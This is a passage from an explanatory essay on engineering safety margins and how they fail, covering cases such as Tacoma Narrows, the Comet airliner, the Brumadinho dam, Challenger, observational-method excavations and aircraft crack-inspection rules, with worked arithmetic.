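They derive that minimum from the correlation's own scatter. Under what they call the 95/95 rule, they must be 95 percent confident that the hottest rod has at least a 95 percent chance of staying below its critical heat flux. Suppose that in 100 tests the measured value divided by the predicted one averages 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and a bell-shaped distribution. If these figures were exact, 95 percent of results would lie above 1 − 1.645 × 0.08, or 0.87. Because they come from only 100 tests, statisticians replace 1.645 with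 1.93:

1 − 1.93 × 0.08 = 0.846

required ratio = 1 / 0.846 = 1.18

With only 20 tests, the multiplier would be 2.40 and the required ratio 1.24. Better data therefore allow a smaller margin, by a rule that everyone can check. The W-3 correlation, which the reactor maker Westinghouse used from the 1960s, required a ratio of 1.30. Westinghouse's later WRB-1 correlation, fitted to tests on rod bundles, requires only 1.17. Neither figure covers a blocked channel or a faulty power reading, so engineers make separate allowances for those.

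American regulators at first required engineers to make pessimistic assumptions when analyzing accidents in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. Under the 1974 rules, for example, engineers had to assume 20 percent more heat from radioactive decay than the standard figure and still keep the calculated temperature of the fuel tubes below 2,200°F (1,204°C). Combining such assumptions gave a large safety margin, but nobody knew how large. It could also distort the calculated course of the accident, because an assumption that is pessimistic at one moment may be optimistic a minute later.

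Since 1988 the regulators have also accepted a realistic calculation if engineers state its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. Engineers commonly run the computer model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their assumed ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall in the lower 95 percent of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the highest of the 59 temperatures exceeds at least 95 percent of the outcomes the model could produce.

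This calculation needs no assumption about the tail of the temperature distribution, and 59 runs are enough for any number of uncertain inputs. But someone still has to choose the ranges of those inputs, and all 59 runs omit any physical effect that the model leaves out. The engineers then compare the highest temperature with the same limit of 2,200°F, which regulators chose by judgement after reviewing tests of how tubes oxidise and turn brittle at high temperatures.

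## How do margins and fitted formulas fail?

The methods that designers of suspension bridges used in the 1930s dealt well with traffic and steady wind but left out the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The 59 runs of a reactor model likewise could not cover an effect they left out.

### Failure modes outside the calculation

Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since at least 1818. In the 1850s John Roebling understood the danger and kept his decks steady with stiffening trusses and diagonal stays. The trusses and stays worked so well that by the 1900s engineers hardly thought about wind-driven motion (Brady, 2013, *The 30 year failure cycle*).

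Meanwhile the theory improved. Petroski credits Leon Moisseiff, the designer of the Tacoma bridge, with the main method that let engineers calculate the forces more accurately and so build lighter bridges. His method accounts for the tension in the cables, which makes a heavily loaded cable resist changes of shape. The cable therefore spreads the weight of a passing truck along the bridge, and the deck can be more flexible than earlier designers had supposed. This was correct for traffic, but engineers had not included in their calculations that a stiff deck also kept the wind from twisting the bridge.

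The George Washington and Tacoma Narrows bridges both had shallow decks, but the George Washington's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, while Tacoma's weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot. Tacoma's span was also 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington.

The wind was blowing at 42 miles per hour when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in November 1940. Its steady push was a quarter of what a wind twice as fast would exert. The danger came from how the deck's movement changed the wind forces on it. As the deck twisted, the air pushed each edge further in the direction it was already moving, which added energy to the motion. Friction in the structure removed some of that energy, but above a certain wind speed the gain exceeded the loss. If each twist were 2 percent larger than the one before, at about 12 twists a minute, the motion would double in three minutes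 and grow tenfold in ten. A deck made of stronger steel, with the same shape, weight and stiffness, would have started twisting at the same wind speed.

Moisseiff had some warning. The Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillated dangerously. A consulting engineer who reviewed the Tacoma design advised the owners to build it only if they made it wider. Moisseiff rejected the advice, citing his experience and his theories.

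De Havilland tested its Comet, the first jet airliner, for the right failure mode but used a misleading sample. In 1953 it put a section of fuselage through about 18,000 cycles of pressure before the section failed, although Petroski writes that engineers did not then think metal fatigue was relevant to jets. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, after only about 1,290 and 900 flights, because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins.

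De Havilland had already used the same section to prove the cabin's strength, by pumping it up to twice its working pressure. This proof load was higher than the rules required, and it made the corners of the windows, where the stress was highest, more resistant to fatigue. Suppose the working pressure stresses a corner to 300 newtons per square millimetre and the metal yields at 400. Doubling the pressure would raise the stress to 600 if the metal stayed elastic, but instead it stretches permanently at 400. When the pressure drops, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner:

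400 − 600 = −200

At working pressure the corner then reaches only 300 − 200, or 100, so cracks grow much more slowly. The airlines' Comets were proof-tested to only about 1.33 times the working pressure. In this example, that would bring the corner just to 400 and leave no protective compression.

Investigators later put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, a sixth of the life of de Havilland's sample. The two lost aircraft had each lasted less than half as long as the one in the tank, because fatigue lives vary widely between similar parts.

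A design change that looks harmless can also introduce a failure mode. The designers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City planned to hang two walkways, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. A nut on each rod would support only the upper walkway. During construction, someone suggested replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, which were less likely to bend during installation. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, so the nut under the upper walkway carried both. If the walkways weighed the same, the nut's load doubled and its factor of safety halved. The walkways fell in 1981 and killed 114 people.

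### Wrong inputs

The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, and only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. Known physics can explain the failure. Peter Szlapka, who sized the steel, had to find the bridge's own weight by the usual repeated calculation. According to Petroski, he stopped too soon and underestimated the weight, so some of his calculated strengths were as much as 20 percent too high.

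An error of 20 percent reduces a factor of safety of 2 to 1.67, which should still be enough. But the main compression members were also too slender. The stress at which a long strut buckles varies as the inverse square of its slenderness, so a strut 30 percent more slender buckles at about 60 percent of the stress. Buckling had not mattered much in earlier cantilever bridges because their members were stubby. The chief engineer, Theodore Cooper, supervised the work from New York and did not act in time on signs of trouble in the steel.

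The German engineer Joachim Scheer found hardly any bridge failure that "could have been prevented by more detailed calculation", as quoted in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), a review of his book. This fits Tacoma Narrows, where the designers had not considered the effect that caused the collapse. It fits Quebec less well, because repeating the ordinary weight calculation would have exposed one of the errors. Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) found that some form of human error was the dominant cause of the failures it considered.

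Engineers have to infer the strength of the ground from a few samples. At the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia, they missed a layer of weak clay beneath a dam that held back tailings, the wet ground-up rock left after a mine extracts the metal. After the first stage of the dam in 1996, the mine raised its crest in stages by about 42 metres. On 4 August 2014, part of the dam gave way without warning.

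The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel's *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) explains how the clay failed. Wet soil gets most of its strength from friction between its particles. Added weight increases this friction by pressing the particles together, but only as water drains out. Until then, the water carries part of the new load and the friction hardly increases, a condition engineers call undrained. The clay had carried heavy loads in its geological past, which had made it stiff and strong enough to support a low dam. Once the dam's weight exceeded those loads, the clay became compressible and could fail undrained. The dam's years of good performance at lower heights were therefore poor evidence of how it would perform once raised.

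The boreholes were too few and of the wrong type to identify the layer. The mine had also built the outer slope much steeper than the original design proposed, at 1.3 metres horizontally for each metre of height instead of 2. The panel concluded that the flatter slope would have prevented the failure, even with the clay. *Mining Must Evolve to Prevent Future Mount Polleys, Reviewers Find* (MacLeod, 2015) reported that the panel's chair, Norbert Morgenstern, compared building on the undetected weak layer to a "loaded gun".

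Island Tides (2015), a local newspaper, reports that in 2007 an inspector asked about the strength of the layer, which a single well log from the early exploration had recorded. The inspector also raised the need to increase the factor of safety from 1.3 to 1.5. The engineer responsible for the dam replied, and the reply apparently satisfied the inspector.

The difference between 1.3 and 1.5 could have mattered. Suppose the clay supplies half of the calculated resistance. With a factor of 1.3, the dam fails if the clay has less than 54 percent of its assumed strength:

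0.65 + 0.54 × 0.65 = 1.0

With a factor of 1.5, the clay could be as weak as 33 percent of the assumed strength. A higher factor can therefore cover a missed layer if the layer isn't too weak, but an engineer who doesn't know about the layer can't tell whether the margin is large enough.

### Brumadinho

At the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, the weak material was in the dam itself. Over 37 years, the mine's owners had raised the dam to 86 metres by building each new bank on tailings that settled behind the one below. On 25 January 2019 the slope collapsed in less than ten seconds, and 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings flowed out within five minutes. BTW Media reports 270 deaths.

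Robertson, de Melo and colleagues found in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (2019) that the tailings were loose, full of water and rich in iron. Rust had probably bonded the grains, making the material stiff but brittle. When the bonds broke, the grains started to pack more closely, but the water between them could not escape quickly enough. The water took over the load, the friction between the grains almost vanished, and the tailings flowed like a heavy liquid.

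A 2018 safety audit calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for undrained failure, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). Dam engineers commonly look for about 1.3 in that condition and 1.5 where the water has time to drain. A company could still declare the dam stable, because the official declaration allowed only a yes or a no.

The 1.09 also depended on water-pressure readings that the summary calls unreliable. At a depth of 20 metres, tailings as heavy as these press down with about 520 kilopascals. In the calculation, their undrained strength is proportional to that pressure minus the water pressure. If engineers take the water pressure as 100 kilopascals when it is really 140, the factor becomes:

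1.09 × (520 − 140) / (520 − 100) = 0.99

The extra 40 kilopascals equal the pressure under about four metres of water, so a fairly ordinary error in the water pressure could have used up the whole margin.

After the collapse, Robertson and colleagues tested the tailings and recalculated the factor of safety using the tailings' peak strength, including the bonds between the grains. They got about 1.5. This explained why the dam had shown no cracks or bulges, which engineers would expect with a true factor close to 1. But the new figure would have been even more misleading as a guide to safety.

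Both calculations compare the total strength along a possible slip surface with the total force pushing the soil along it. They assume that soil keeps its full strength as it moves, as ductile steel does. Suppose the surface has ten equal strips, each with a peak strength of 150 units, and the total force is 1,000. The factor of safety is 1.5. Some strips carry more than others, and may reach their peak while the rest still have strength to spare. In ductile soil they go on carrying 150. If they suddenly drop to 20, the loss of four strips is enough to bring down the slope, because the remaining strength is less than the force:

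6 × 150 + 4 × 20 = 980

Small changes were enough to start such a loss of strength at Brumadinho. The panel attributed the collapse to slow creep inside the dam, combined with heavy rain that slightly weakened the drier tailings near the top. Wates (2024), in *Application of bursting pressure and conventional drained behavioural theory to the Brumadinho*, examines the failure with conventional drained theory instead. The panel's account fits the video of the collapse and the small movements that satellites had recorded. Instruments on the dam gave no warning, and a drone video from seven days before the collapse showed nothing wrong.

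Engineers had known for years that the margins were thin. For the sixth raising, in 2000, they calculated factors of safety lower than required. They judged the factors for the seventh acceptable, and the dam eventually rose another 25 metres. Jasi reports in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* that a committee set up by Vale, the dam's owner, found that the company had known about safety problems since 2003.

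### Redefined margins

NASA officials changed what "safety factor" measured when they claimed a factor of three for eroded rubber rings in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. The rings had eroded to a depth of one-third of their radius.

They also had a formula for the erosion, which Feynman examined in his appendix on the Challenger accident. It assumed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring, and used reasonable physics to calculate the heat at that point. The next step was a fitted curve, based on data for a similar material:

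erosion ∝ heat^0.58

The measured erosion was sometimes twice what the curve predicted and sometimes half. Suppose the formula predicts erosion to a third of the radius. A result twice as high, which had already occurred in the data, takes it to two-thirds and halves the supposed factor, from 3 to 1.5. If the gas also delivers twice as much heat, the erosion rises by another factor of 2^0.58, or 1.49:

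1/3 × 2 × 1.49 = 0.99

That is almost exactly one radius, the depth at which the ring had failed in an experiment. Nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint. Gas had also leaked past rings with little or no erosion, and the formula did not cover that kind of failure.

Feynman objected to trusting the result of a curve fit, rather than to curve fitting as such, when he wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Engineers use a fitted exponent or coefficient safely when they know its scatter and stay within its tested range, as they do with reactor fuel. If results vary by a factor of two, a factor of safety of two covers only that scatter.

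Officials also treated earlier flights as evidence that the rings were safe. The Shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. By the same arithmetic as for Stephenson's bridges, 24 successes make a failure rate above 12 percent unlikely but do not rule out a rate of 5 percent. NASA's managers claimed a rate of about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The erosion on those flights further weakened the evidence of safety, because it showed that the joints were not working as designed.

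Petroski suggests that a second ring in each joint may have added to the false confidence. The earlier Titan III rocket had a successful joint with only one ring. The second ring looked like extra protection, but it also made checking that both rings were properly seated more difficult.

Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. NASA later applied the rule to individual components because engineers replaced parts so often. Then they found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. The earliest appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for all the blades.

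Someone who objected that the twofold margin had gone would hear that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that was 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 seemed cautious. The limit looks very different when the rule starts from the blades that cracked:

| Basis for the limit | Limit (seconds at full power) |
|---|---|
| Half the last crack-free inspection, at 1,100 | 550 |
| Half the time of the earliest crack, at 1,375 | 688 |
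| NASA's limit | 1,375 |
| Half the best turbine's run, at 3,800 | 1,900 |

Two other turbines that ran for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. An inspection at 1,100 seconds found no cracks, so the crack recorded at 1,375 seconds could have formed any time after that inspection. Later tests produced cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

Finally, NASA argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had failed, and cracks were a maintenance problem for inspectors to manage between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and no blade had broken off. But he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough to last through a mission. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose rule NASA had adopted, counted a crack as a failure, so the time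 between a crack and a break was additional margin. NASA had begun to rely on that margin without the models and material tests needed to measure it.

### Sibly and Walker's 30-year pattern

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker suggested that major bridge failures recur about every 30 years because engineers gradually extend a successful design beyond the conditions in which it works. They examined 143 accidents and picked out the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. The last cases were the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne and the Cleddau Bridge in Wales, two steel box-girder bridges that collapsed during construction in 1970. Firth's *Learning from history* records 35 deaths at West Gate and four at Cleddau.

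Sibly and Walker argued that the designers had generally made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. They attributed the collapses to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" (quoted by Brady). An effect that hardly mattered in early examples became critical as the design grew longer or lighter. By then a new generation of engineers, which arrives roughly every thirty years, had forgotten the method's limits.

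The gaps between the failures are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this timing only as "a point for discussion". If the three middle failures had happened at random times between 1847 and 1970, all four gaps would fall between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. Sibly and Walker did not choose their cases at random, though, and a list of 143 accidents contains many evenly spaced sets of five. The pattern also leaves out the Ashtabula Bridge in Ohio, whose collapse killed about 90 people in 1876, and the Silver Bridge on the Ohio River, whose collapse killed 46 in 1967.

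A prediction is a fairer test, because nobody can choose the cases in advance. In 1993 Petroski suggested that a failure was due around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. None collapsed, and in American Scientist (2004) he instead counted two footbridges that had closed because they swayed, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and London's Millennium Bridge. Discover treated a later collapse as the predicted failure, seven years late. Petroski excluded the Minneapolis bridge that fell in 2007, because its steel connecting plates were too small. If swaying footbridges count and the date can slip by several years, almost any 30-year period will contain a match.

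The claim about stretching a design is more plausible, but the length of the span is a poor guide to the danger:

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Longest earlier span of its type (feet) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth, 1890 | 1,710 | about 850 | Success |
| Quebec, 1907 | 1,800 | 1,710 | Collapse |
| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 | 1,800 | Success |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 4,200 | Collapse |

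The two successful bridges roughly doubled the record span for their type. Quebec exceeded the record for its type by 5 percent, and Tacoma Narrows did not exceed the record for its type. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was unusually long either. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a wind force that may have been barely a fifth of the real one, so its collapse fits better among the failures caused by wrong inputs.

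One possible explanation is that engineers who know they are far beyond experience take more care. The designers of the Forth Bridge, working soon after the Tay disaster, made it massive, and Stephenson was similarly cautious with the Britannia Bridge. Four bridges cannot prove this, but they do show that a small step beyond experience can be fatal even when larger ones have been safe. The designers at Quebec and Tacoma had made their bridges more slender, which introduced the behaviour that destroyed them.

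The same thing can happen when engineers change how they join the parts. Petroski, writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), cites the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of which broke apart in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships. A crack in a riveted hull often stopped at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it could continue into the next one. The strength of the riveted seams alone did not show that they protected the ship in this way.

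The footbridges illustrate this mechanism well, though they are weak evidence for the 30-year cycle. Walkers push a bridge left with one step and right with the next, so the sideways push repeats at half the rate of their footsteps. Designers had ignored this push because most footbridges did not respond to it. The new bridges were long and light enough to sway at that rate, and people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The Solferino swayed on its first day, even though 150 people had danced on it before it opened to test for vibration.

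Long cable-stayed bridges have also moved in unexpected ways. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the wind shook the cables by as much as four feet. Engineers fitted an adjustable damper to one cable, saw it stay still while nearby cables swung, and then added dampers to the rest.

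## What do engineers do when no margin can be justified in advance?

The engineers at the Dong Ting Lake Bridge could correct their design because the swinging was easy to see and they had time to fix it. Engineers who dig deep holes in cities have made this kind of observation a formal design method.

### The observational method

Boreholes sample so little of the ground that a designer is always partly guessing. If she assumes the worst soil that the boreholes allow, she may pay for steel that the hole does not need. If she assumes average soil, she saves money but may be wrong. Karl Terzaghi, the founder of modern soil mechanics, and his colleague Ralph Peck preferred to start from the likely conditions and correct the design as the work exposed the real ones. Peck gave the procedure its usual form in his Rankine Lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied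 Soil Mechanics* (1969). In outline, the engineer has to:

1. Explore the site well enough to know the general pattern of the ground.
2. Work out the most probable conditions, and the worst that the evidence allows.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose something to measure, such as the movement of a wall, and calculate its value under both sets of conditions.
5. Decide in advance how to respond to every significant departure from the expected value.
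6. Build, measure, and change the design if the readings call for it.

The fifth step is easy to skip. Peck commented on a 1961 paper by Terzaghi in *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*. He suspected that some designers had no plan for bad ground. Because bad ground is uncommon, most of them would get away with it and take credit for an economical design. Peck called this an abuse of soil mechanics.

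### A 22-metre pit in Birmingham

In *Application of the Observational Method on High Speed Two retaining structures*, Liew, Wride and colleagues describe a pit at the western end of a railway tunnel in Birmingham. It is 60 metres long, 33 wide and up to 22 deep. Concrete walls 1.2 metres thick hold back the ground, and the original design braced them with permanent concrete props and a level of temporary steel props.

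The ground is mudstone, somewhere between very stiff clay and very weak rock. Drilling disturbs it, so the samples seem weaker than the ground they came from. When the contractor dug a similar pit at the other end of the tunnel, the walls moved less than the engineers had calculated. The engineers then adjusted the stiffness of the ground in their computer model until it reproduced the real movements. Five metres into the hardest layer, the adjusted stiffness was 500 meganewtons per square metre, compared with the 200 assumed in the design.

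For the western pit, they proposed to leave out the steel props unless the walls moved too far. They would stop at five depths and compare the movement with two trigger values:

| Depth below first stop (m) | Amber trigger (mm) | Red trigger (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 13.5 | 15 | 23 |

While the wall's movement was below the amber level, the crew could keep digging without steel props. Between amber and red, they had to take readings more often and could continue only if the wall was moving slowly enough and the other instruments showed nothing worrying. At red, they had to brace the walls unless everyone agreed that the movement would stay within the limit. They could use the steel props or cast 300 millimetres of concrete across the whole floor within 24 hours of reaching red.

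The gap between the triggers has to allow for this response time. At the last stop, the gap is 8 millimetres. A wall moving at 1 millimetre a day would take eight days to cross it, which is ample, but at 10 millimetres a day the wall would reach the red trigger before the concrete was in place.

The walls moved about 10 millimetres at most, and the steel props were not installed. But in the cutting next to the pit, heavy rain in October 2023 pushed the movement past the amber limit. The crews there reached full depth in 2024.

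Peck would start with a lighter design and add support if necessary. Chen, Nicholson and colleagues (2015), in *Application of the Observational Method on Crossrail projects*, contrast his approach with later British guidance, which starts from a design that meets the code and removes support when the readings justify it. Engineers took this more cautious approach at Tottenham Court Road station in London. If the readings had been bad, they would have built what the code required. But after three stages of digging, the wall had moved 13 millimetres instead of the predicted 23, so they left out the lowest level of props, which saved four weeks and £715,000.

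Progress was less smooth at Old Oak Common, a station in west London. Angelino, Sharratt and Hardy explain in *Effective Implementation of the Observational Method for the HS2 Old Oak Common* that the plan to omit the props relied on speed. Clay behind a wall pushes harder as water gradually moves through it, so digging quickly reduced the calculated forces in the wall by 20 to 25 percent. But work that should have taken 79 days typically took 150. The wall readings at one instrument passed amber and slowly approached red, while the clay at the bottom of the excavation moved by 0.5 to 1 millimetre a month. Installing the props would have taken extra time, so the team hurried to cast the permanent floor instead, and the forces stayed within the wall's strength.

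Some instruments recorded movement that followed the air temperature, and others showed sudden jumps between readings. The team judged many of these movements to be false and reset the readings. This was reasonable, but a team can mistake a real movement for a false one, so it helps to have a second type of instrument to check against.

Despite the savings, engineers have adopted the method slowly and inconsistently. *Application of new observational method on deep excavation retaining wall design* attributes this partly to a lack of guidance.

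### Two grain elevators

Peck ruled the method out where nobody can change the design during construction or where the measurements cannot give a warning in time. He illustrated the second case with two grain elevators that stood close together on almost identical soil, both resting on vertical piles driven through soft ground.

After about 20 years, the first elevator was visibly shifting sideways. The movement doubled roughly every five years and eventually exceeded a foot, which alarmed the owners into adding support. The second elevator did not appear to move, so everyone thought it was safer. Then a minor incident slightly changed its loads, and it collapsed completely within a day or two.

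The second elevator also had a few sloping timber piles, which were stiff enough to prevent the movement but not strong enough to carry the growing force. When one or a few of them broke, the soft soil could not take over the load quickly enough. Peck admitted that if he had been consulted beforehand, he would probably have recommended careful measurements and no repairs until the movement accelerated. The elevator would still have collapsed. The dam at Brumadinho had a similar weakness, and its instruments gave no warning either.

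Even a rough analysis of the foundation would have shown that the sloping piles were the danger. Engineers therefore need enough theory to know whether there will be warning signs before a failure, even if they cannot calculate the load that will cause it.

### Breaking things on purpose

If a failure gives no warning in service, engineers can try to cause it earlier, somewhere safe. In December 1969 an American F-111 warplane lost a wing after about 100 hours of flying because of a flaw in a steel forging. The Air Force then put the rest of the fleet through a proof test, which shows that each finished article can bear at least the load applied. Crews chilled each aircraft to about −40 degrees and bent its wings on a rig.

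Cold makes this steel more brittle, so a shorter crack can break it. The critical crack length varies as the square of the ratio of the metal's toughness to the stress. Suppose the cold lowers the toughness by 20 percent and the rig applies the highest load expected in flight. The critical length on the rig is then 0.8², or 64 percent, of the critical length in flight. If the wing survives, the parts that the rig fully loaded have no crack longer than that, and any crack they do have needs time to grow to the critical length in flight. The aircraft needs another test before that time runs out.

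A test to destruction measures a structure's actual strength by loading it until it breaks. In February 2006, Airbus bent the wing of an A380, with nobody on board, until it broke at about 1.45 times limit load. This was only about 3 percent below the required 1.5, but it did not meet the rules, so Airbus strengthened the wing.

Loading a structure once cannot reveal slow wear, so manufacturers also load a complete airframe thousands of times. Boeing reports that such tests on airliners from the 737 Next Generation to the 787 have supported its method, which aims for less than a 1 percent probability of cracking in the first 20 years. Any of these tests can mislead if the test sample differs from the aircraft in service, as de Havilland's Comet test fuselage did.

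### Growing in small steps

Engineers can limit the risk of each new machine by increasing its size in small steps, since they can't test a full-sized prototype of everything to failure. In 1983 West Germany started up Growian, a 3-megawatt wind turbine with a rotor 100 metres across, far larger than any commercial machine of the time. Its hub cracked, and it ran for only about 420 hours. Danish firms were then selling turbines of about 55 kilowatts, with rotors 15 metres across. They repaired what broke and made the next model somewhat bigger, reaching 500 kilowatts in the early 1990s and 3 megawatts about ten years later.

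The Danish firms could increase turbine size in steps because a failed turbine in a field does limited damage and they had many small turbines to learn from. This approach also requires waiting long enough between steps for trouble to appear, since a machine that should last 20 years may look sound after two. Raising the Mount Polley dam in stages did not help its owners, because the clay beneath it showed no sign of trouble before failing.

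### Backups that fail together

Redundancy means providing more than one part to do the same job. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its controls. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and debris cut the pipes of all three systems, which ran close together in the tail. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

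Suppose each of the three systems fails on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the others. All three then fail together on 1 flight in a billion. If a burst engine also cuts all three on 1 flight in a million, the total rate is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher. A fourth system with its pipes in the same place would hardly lower that rate.

For this reason, nuclear regulators look for more than spare equipment. *Safety concept evaluation with failure tolerance analysis* (2025), a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, reviews Finnish rules that require backups to be physically separate and of different types, and successive layers of defence to be independent of one another.

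### How often to look for a crack

After the F-111 accident, the US Air Force began to assume that its aircraft already contain cracks. Its damage-tolerance rules date from 1974, according to the US Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011). A designer can make the structure fail-safe, so that other parts carry the load when one breaks, or make sure that any crack grows slowly enough for inspectors to find it before the part breaks. The rules emphasized slow growth because many parts of combat aircraft had no backup.

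The US Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) sets the first inspection at half the time a crack would take to grow from its assumed initial length to its critical length. After that, engineers assume that the inspectors missed a crack just too short to find, and they schedule the next inspection at half the time this crack would take to reach the critical length.

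For many metals, the growth in each flight is roughly proportional to the cube of the stress and to the crack length raised to the power 1.5. The time a crack takes to grow from length *a*₁ to length *a*₂ is then proportional to:

1/√*a*₁ − 1/√*a*₂

Suppose a crack beside a bolt hole starts at 0.05 inches and becomes critical at 1 inch after 10,000 flight hours. The first inspection is due at 5,000 hours. A design handbook hosted by AFGROW, a crack-growth software project, assumes that inspectors who leave the bolts in thin metal may miss a crack of 0.25 inches. The formula gives 2,880 hours for that crack to reach 1 inch, so inspections repeat every 1,440 hours:

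| Flight hours | Length of the original crack (inches) | Long enough to find? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.13 | No |
| 6,440 | 0.20 | No |
| 7,880 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 9,320 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | The part breaks |

Halving the time gives the inspectors a second chance if they miss the crack at 7,880 hours. It also leaves room for errors in the growth calculation, and AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* gives this as the reason for the extra time. If the inspectors take the bolts out, the handbook assumes that they can find a crack as short as the original one. The repeat interval then rises to 5,000 hours, so fewer inspections are needed, though each takes more work.

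Crack growth rate rises with the cube of stress in this calculation. If an aircraft flies harder than planned and its stresses are 10 percent higher, its cracks grow 1.33 times as fast, which shortens the growth period by about a quarter. The Air Force therefore tracks how each aircraft flies and adjusts its inspections.

The method stops protecting an aircraft once many small cracks develop close together. In 1988, cracks at neighbouring rivet holes joined on an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii. A large piece of the cabin roof tore off, and a flight attendant died. Under the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, inspections no longer count as sufficient protection once such widespread damage begins.

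### Protection without a probability

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 safety principles from the engineering literature into four groups:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the danger, for example by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one.
- **Safety reserves** are spare strength, such as a factor of safety.
- **Safe fail** means that a failure does limited harm. A train stops if the driver lets go of the handle, and a ship carries lifeboats.
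- **Procedural safeguards** depend on people. Hansson's *Safety Engineering* includes inspections, the reporting of incidents, and workers' authority to stop a process they think is dangerous.

Möller and Hansson distinguish risk, where engineers know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. A fireproof wall resists a fire whatever started it, so engineers don't have to list the causes first. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of Sweden's plan to bury nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, the plan has more barriers than it needs. But if the copper failed for a reason the analysis left out, the clay and rock might still hold the waste.

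Hansson would fit lifeboats to a new ship even if its calculated chance of sinking were so low that they would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. His reason is that the calculation may be wrong. The Titanic's builders trusted its watertight compartments, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board, although that was more than the law required.

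Someone who prefers probabilities can reach the same answer. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a billion, and society will pay $10 million to save a life. The lifeboats are then worth buying if the real chance is at least 100 times higher, or 1 in 10 million. If the chance of sinking would be 1 in 100 when the calculation is badly wrong, a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an error is enough to justify the lifeboats. Hardly anyone could be sure that the chance of such an error in a new design is lower than that. This fits Vrouwenvelder's view that degrees of belief can in principle cover every uncertainty. Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for its own errors in this way, and the 1 in 100,000 figure would indeed be a guess.

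The objection is stronger against a second set of lifeboats or a fourth barrier around the waste. Hansson's argument applies to these too, since the calculation may always be wrong, and the argument gives no point at which to stop adding protection. Vrouwenvelder notes that the international standard for structural reliability requires structures to be economic as well as fit for use. Hansson himself points out that extra protection can lead people to take more risks. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

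## Does theory eventually replace rules of thumb?

Hansson wants extra barriers because a calculation may leave something out. As theory improves, calculations should leave out less, so engineers might need fewer margins and fitted constants. Philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1850s about whether theory will eventually replace these devices altogether.

### Rules and laws

The philosopher Mario Bunge thought that engineering rules should rest on scientific laws. In *Technology as Applied Science*, Bunge (1966) objected that people mistake technologies for crafts and regard them as free of theory. In *Towards a Technoethics*, Bunge explains that a law has the form "if M, then G", either always or with a fixed probability. An engineer who wants G can turn the law into the rule "to get G, do M". For example, a beam's sag grows with the cube of its span, so an engineer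 can reduce the sag to an eighth by halving the span. Bunge also includes side effects in the law, so that the engineer has to weigh them. In this example, halving the span may require a column in the middle of the room.

A rule that no scientific law supports is only a rule of thumb, which Bunge calls "hardly defensible or criticizable except as regards its efficiency". A mason, for example, could report that his buttresses had stood but could not explain why the next one should stand. On this view, a rule of thumb is provisional until somebody finds the law that supports it.

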